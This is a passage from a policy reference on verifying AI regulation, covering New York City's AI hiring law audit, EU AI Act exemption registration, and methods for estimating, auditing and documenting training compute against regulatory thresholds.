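In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The city department responsible for enforcing it had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

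Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published bias audits. The city had therefore missed problems among employers that had published audits, and the comparison doesn't cover those that hadn't. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it relied mainly on complaints and most of the test complaints were misrouted. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint.

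Wright and colleagues would change the definition to cover any tool that reduces information about applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An official could then check a claim by examining the software, much as officials applying the orphan subset rule examine the drug.

### A European exemption that leaves a record

The EU also lets companies decide that some of its AI rules do not apply to them, but it makes them register the decision. A provider can claim an exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules, even for a listed use such as recruitment, if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, the system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

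- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data, for example to predict how well they will work. A tool that ranks job applicants by expected performance therefore could not qualify for the exemption, but a tool that converts their applications into a common format could.

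The provider must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities on request. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in November 2025. The EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Parliament and the member states' governments restored the duty, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, keeps it but removes two items from the information providers must enter.

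This is better than the New York arrangement because officials can see who claims the exemption and ask for the reasons. If half the recruitment tools in the database claimed to do only preparatory work, a regulator would know which claims to examine. But nobody has to approve a claim before the product goes on sale, and a company that doesn't register is as hard to find as a New York employer that discloses nothing.

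It is too early to tell how well the register works. The registration duty has formally applied since August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027.

### From notification to designation

The EU's procedure for systemic-risk models is stricter. A provider must notify the Commission when its model passes 10^25 training operations. The law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the model stays in the category unless the provider rebuts that presumption. The Commission doesn't have to test the model first, and it can also designate a model that its provider has not reported.

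Suppose a provider wastes much of its computing budget and produces a mediocre model with 4 × 10^25 operations. The provider can't use its compute figure to get the model out of the category, so it needs test results comparing the model with the most advanced ones. A provider that says its model used 9 × 10^24 operations makes a simpler claim, which depends only on arithmetic and records. But it does not have to send that claim to anyone, so the Commission would need another reason to investigate.

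The procedure therefore works well when a company admits that its model has crossed the threshold. To check a claim that a model is below the threshold, an official needs a way to reconstruct the total.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × utilisation

The peak speed is the most a chip can do in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve during training, after time lost to waiting for data and for one another. If a developer trains a model for 60 days (5.18 million seconds) on 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, the total is

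20,000 × (5.18 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25

The other method is the rule of thumb used throughout this reference, 6 × parameters × tokens. If the same model has 300 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 23 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2.3 × 10^13), which is again about 4.1 × 10^25. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those.

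The methods draw on different records, so an auditor can use one to test the other. If the developer reported only 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2.7 × 10^25, leaving about a third of the hardware total unexplained. The gap could be innocent, since some training methods repeat part of a calculation to save memory, and a crash can force a developer to redo several days' work. The developer might also have left out a later stage of training. The mismatch doesn't show which explanation is right, but the auditor can ask the developer to account for the missing third.

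This model is clearly above the European threshold and below the American one. At 100% utilisation, which no real training run reaches, the chips could have performed 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 60 days, so anyone who knew the number of chips, their peak speed and the dates could be confident that the main run stayed below the American threshold of 10^26.

With 50,000 chips over the same 60 days, the answer depends on utilisation.

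| Utilisation | Training compute | Above the American threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10^26 | Yes |

All four figures are plausible. The total passes 10^26 at about 38.6% utilisation, so an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and dates might still be unable to classify the model. Outsiders usually know much less, as the mistaken estimates of Claude's training compute showed.

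The developer's logs can show whether the main training run crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, because they record how many tokens the chips processed. If the model has 400 billion parameters, each token takes 2.4 × 10^12 operations, so the run reaches the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens.

Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an estimate that assumes the wrong format could be off by a factor of two. Reinforcement learning adds operations that the formula does not capture well, because the model generates a lot of text and learns from only some of it. Hardware records give a better estimate for that stage.

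### Who could do the checking

| Who checks | What they can see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Any record the law lets it demand | A company it has no reason to suspect |
| An outside auditor | Training logs, code, invoices and staff | Work that the client conceals |
| A cloud provider | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | What the chips were doing, and any chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere |
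| A whistleblower | Hidden training runs or instructions to miscount | Anything outside that person's own work |

The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines when a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, according to A&O Shearman. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes California's SB 53 as a law under which companies disclose information and government bodies verify it. They say the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

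**Outside auditors.** An auditor who works inside the company can compare the two estimates with the original logs. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House.

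Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will examine training compute. They should, because checking a claim such as Anthropic's statement about the training compute of its 2026 models would be a useful early test. The accord does not apply to developers that have not signed it.

**Cloud providers.** A cloud provider's bill can settle an easy case. In the example with 20,000 chips, it would show 28.8 million chip-hours, too few to reach 10^26 operations at 16-bit speeds. With 50,000 chips, it would show 72 million, and the provider would also need to know the utilisation. A developer could also split its training between two cloud companies or use its own data centre. Cloud records are therefore better for testing a developer's figures than for finding developers that have filed none.

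**Whistleblowers.** An engineer may be the only person outside management who knows that a company trained a model on rented chips and left them out of the count. SB 53's protection for safety staff may not cover the people who run training jobs. It also applies only if the employer is a frontier developer, and an employee who suspects a miscount can't be sure the employer is one until someone has checked the records. The misrouted calls in New York also show that a complaint channel needs trained staff.

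These checks work best together. A whistleblower or a record of a large chip order can give a regulator reason to demand the file, which an auditor can then test against the cloud provider's bills.

### How accurate an audit could be

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing and regularly publish how they divide it between research, customers and other uses. Each entry for a research job would record who ran it, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the dates, and the code and data involved. A third-party auditor would verify the published figures.

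They consider this basic method too weak if a company has a strong reason to cheat. They argue that auditing with additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. This is their estimate for a well-designed system, and nobody has yet tested it on a company trying to mislead its auditor.

The 6% error applies to how a company divides its computing, and the error for a single training run could be larger or smaller. If it were also 6%, an auditor could confidently classify any model with a reported total below about 9.4 × 10^25 operations or above about 1.06 × 10^26. In the example with 50,000 chips, an outsider's estimates ranged from 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. The audit would therefore narrow the uncertain range from about 4 × 10^25 operations to about 1.2 × 10^25.

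Dean and Larsen worry most about distortions that don't require an outright lie, such as using computing power outside the company or giving work a misleading label. A developer claiming to be below a threshold might describe the last month of training as a research experiment. To detect this, an auditor would have to follow the model's weights from one computing job to the next, because any job that changed the finished model's weights was part of its training, whatever the company called it.

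### Secrecy, cost and independence

AI companies have a legitimate reason to guard their training records. A rival that knows a model has 300 billion parameters and took 4.1 × 10^25 operations to train can use the formula to work out that the developer used about 23 trillion tokens. With the logs, the rival could learn much more about how the developer trains its models.

This is a good argument against publishing the whole file, but a law can give each reader a different amount of detail. The public could learn only that a model used fewer than 5 × 10^25 operations, the regulator could receive the total, and the auditor could inspect the logs only on the company's premises. Secrecy makes the auditor's mistakes harder to notice, so a second official body should be able to reopen a sample of files. GAO could find the gaps in the FDA's reviews only because the FDA had kept the forms.

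Cost is a weaker objection to auditing large training runs. At $3 per chip-hour, the run with 50,000 chips costs $216 million and the one with 20,000 chips $86 million. A hypothetical $500,000 audit would add 0.2% to the larger bill and 0.6% to the smaller one. The same audit would be unreasonable for a company that had spent $830 on fine-tuning, because it would cost about 600 times as much as the fine-tuning.

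The check should therefore depend on how close a model is to the threshold. With the lower filing threshold of 2 × 10^25 suggested earlier, a developer could submit a signed file for a model up to 5 × 10^25 and an audited file for a model above that. The model trained on 20,000 chips would need only the signed file, because even a large mistake would not change its status.

Auditor independence is the hardest of the three problems. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions. Even under Illinois's independence rules, an auditor may hope for next year's contract. Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller's staff in New York found potential violations, including in auditor independence. Wright and colleagues also cite air pollution research that found false data from both regulated companies and the outside auditors meant to check them.

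A state could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fund that all developers contribute to. It could also have a second auditor repeat a few randomly chosen audits. It would then be hard to find enough people who understand large training runs and have not recently worked for one of a handful of companies.

### What a claim to be below the threshold should contain

A company that requests orphan status has to submit its patient figures and explain where they came from. A developer that claims its model is below a compute threshold could do the same with its compute figures. Each item in the table addresses a way to miscount or to game the definition.

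| Item in the file | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The model's name and version, the threshold, the total claimed and its margin of error | The auditor has a definite claim to test |
| Every model it came from, including base models, merged models and teachers, with the compute for each | A developer could otherwise restart the count with a derived model |
| The type and number of chips, the dates and the chip-hours, with invoices for rented chips | The hardware estimate depends on them |
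| Measured utilisation and the number format | They can decide a close case |
| Parameters used per token and the number of training tokens, with an explanation of any gap between the two estimates | One estimate tests the other |
| Compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating training data | A developer could otherwise report only the main run |
| Any work left out of the total, and the reason | An auditor can look for training under another name |
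| Further training that the developer plans | The model could cross the threshold later |
| The signature of a responsible executive and, for an audited file, the auditor's report with any discrepancies it could not resolve | Someone is accountable for the figures |

Where the answer is "none", the file should record that, as the FDA's revised form does. A developer that used no teacher model would have to state so explicitly. If an investigator later found that the developer had used one, the developer would have made a false statement rather than left the information out by oversight.

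The law should punish a false statement in the file whichever category the model turns out to belong to. Otherwise a company could argue that the penalties apply only to frontier developers and that it was never one. The FDA can already revoke orphan status for a false statement. The developer should also have to update the file after further training, just as European officials recheck a drug's orphan status before it goes on sale.

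If a company claims to be too small for the heavier duties, the file would also need the company's revenue and a list of its affiliates. Financial auditors already check such records, so verifying them should be easier than counting operations.

Some claims will remain doubtful even with a complete file. Suppose the developer with 50,000 chips reports a utilisation of 36.5%, which gives 9.5 × 10^25 operations for the main run. The formula gives 9.4 × 10^25, a close match. Reinforcement learning adds 4 × 10^24, bringing the total to about 9.9 × 10^25. With a 6% margin of error, the true total could be as high as 1.05 × 10^26, so an auditor could not honestly certify that the model is below the threshold.

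The law should count doubt about whether a model is below the threshold against the developer, because the developer controls the records. A model would be outside the category only if the top of its error range was below 10^26. With a 6% error, the developer could report at most 9.4 × 10^25. If better records reduced the error to 2%, it could report up to 9.8 × 10^25, so a company that wanted to train close to the threshold would have a reason to keep good records.
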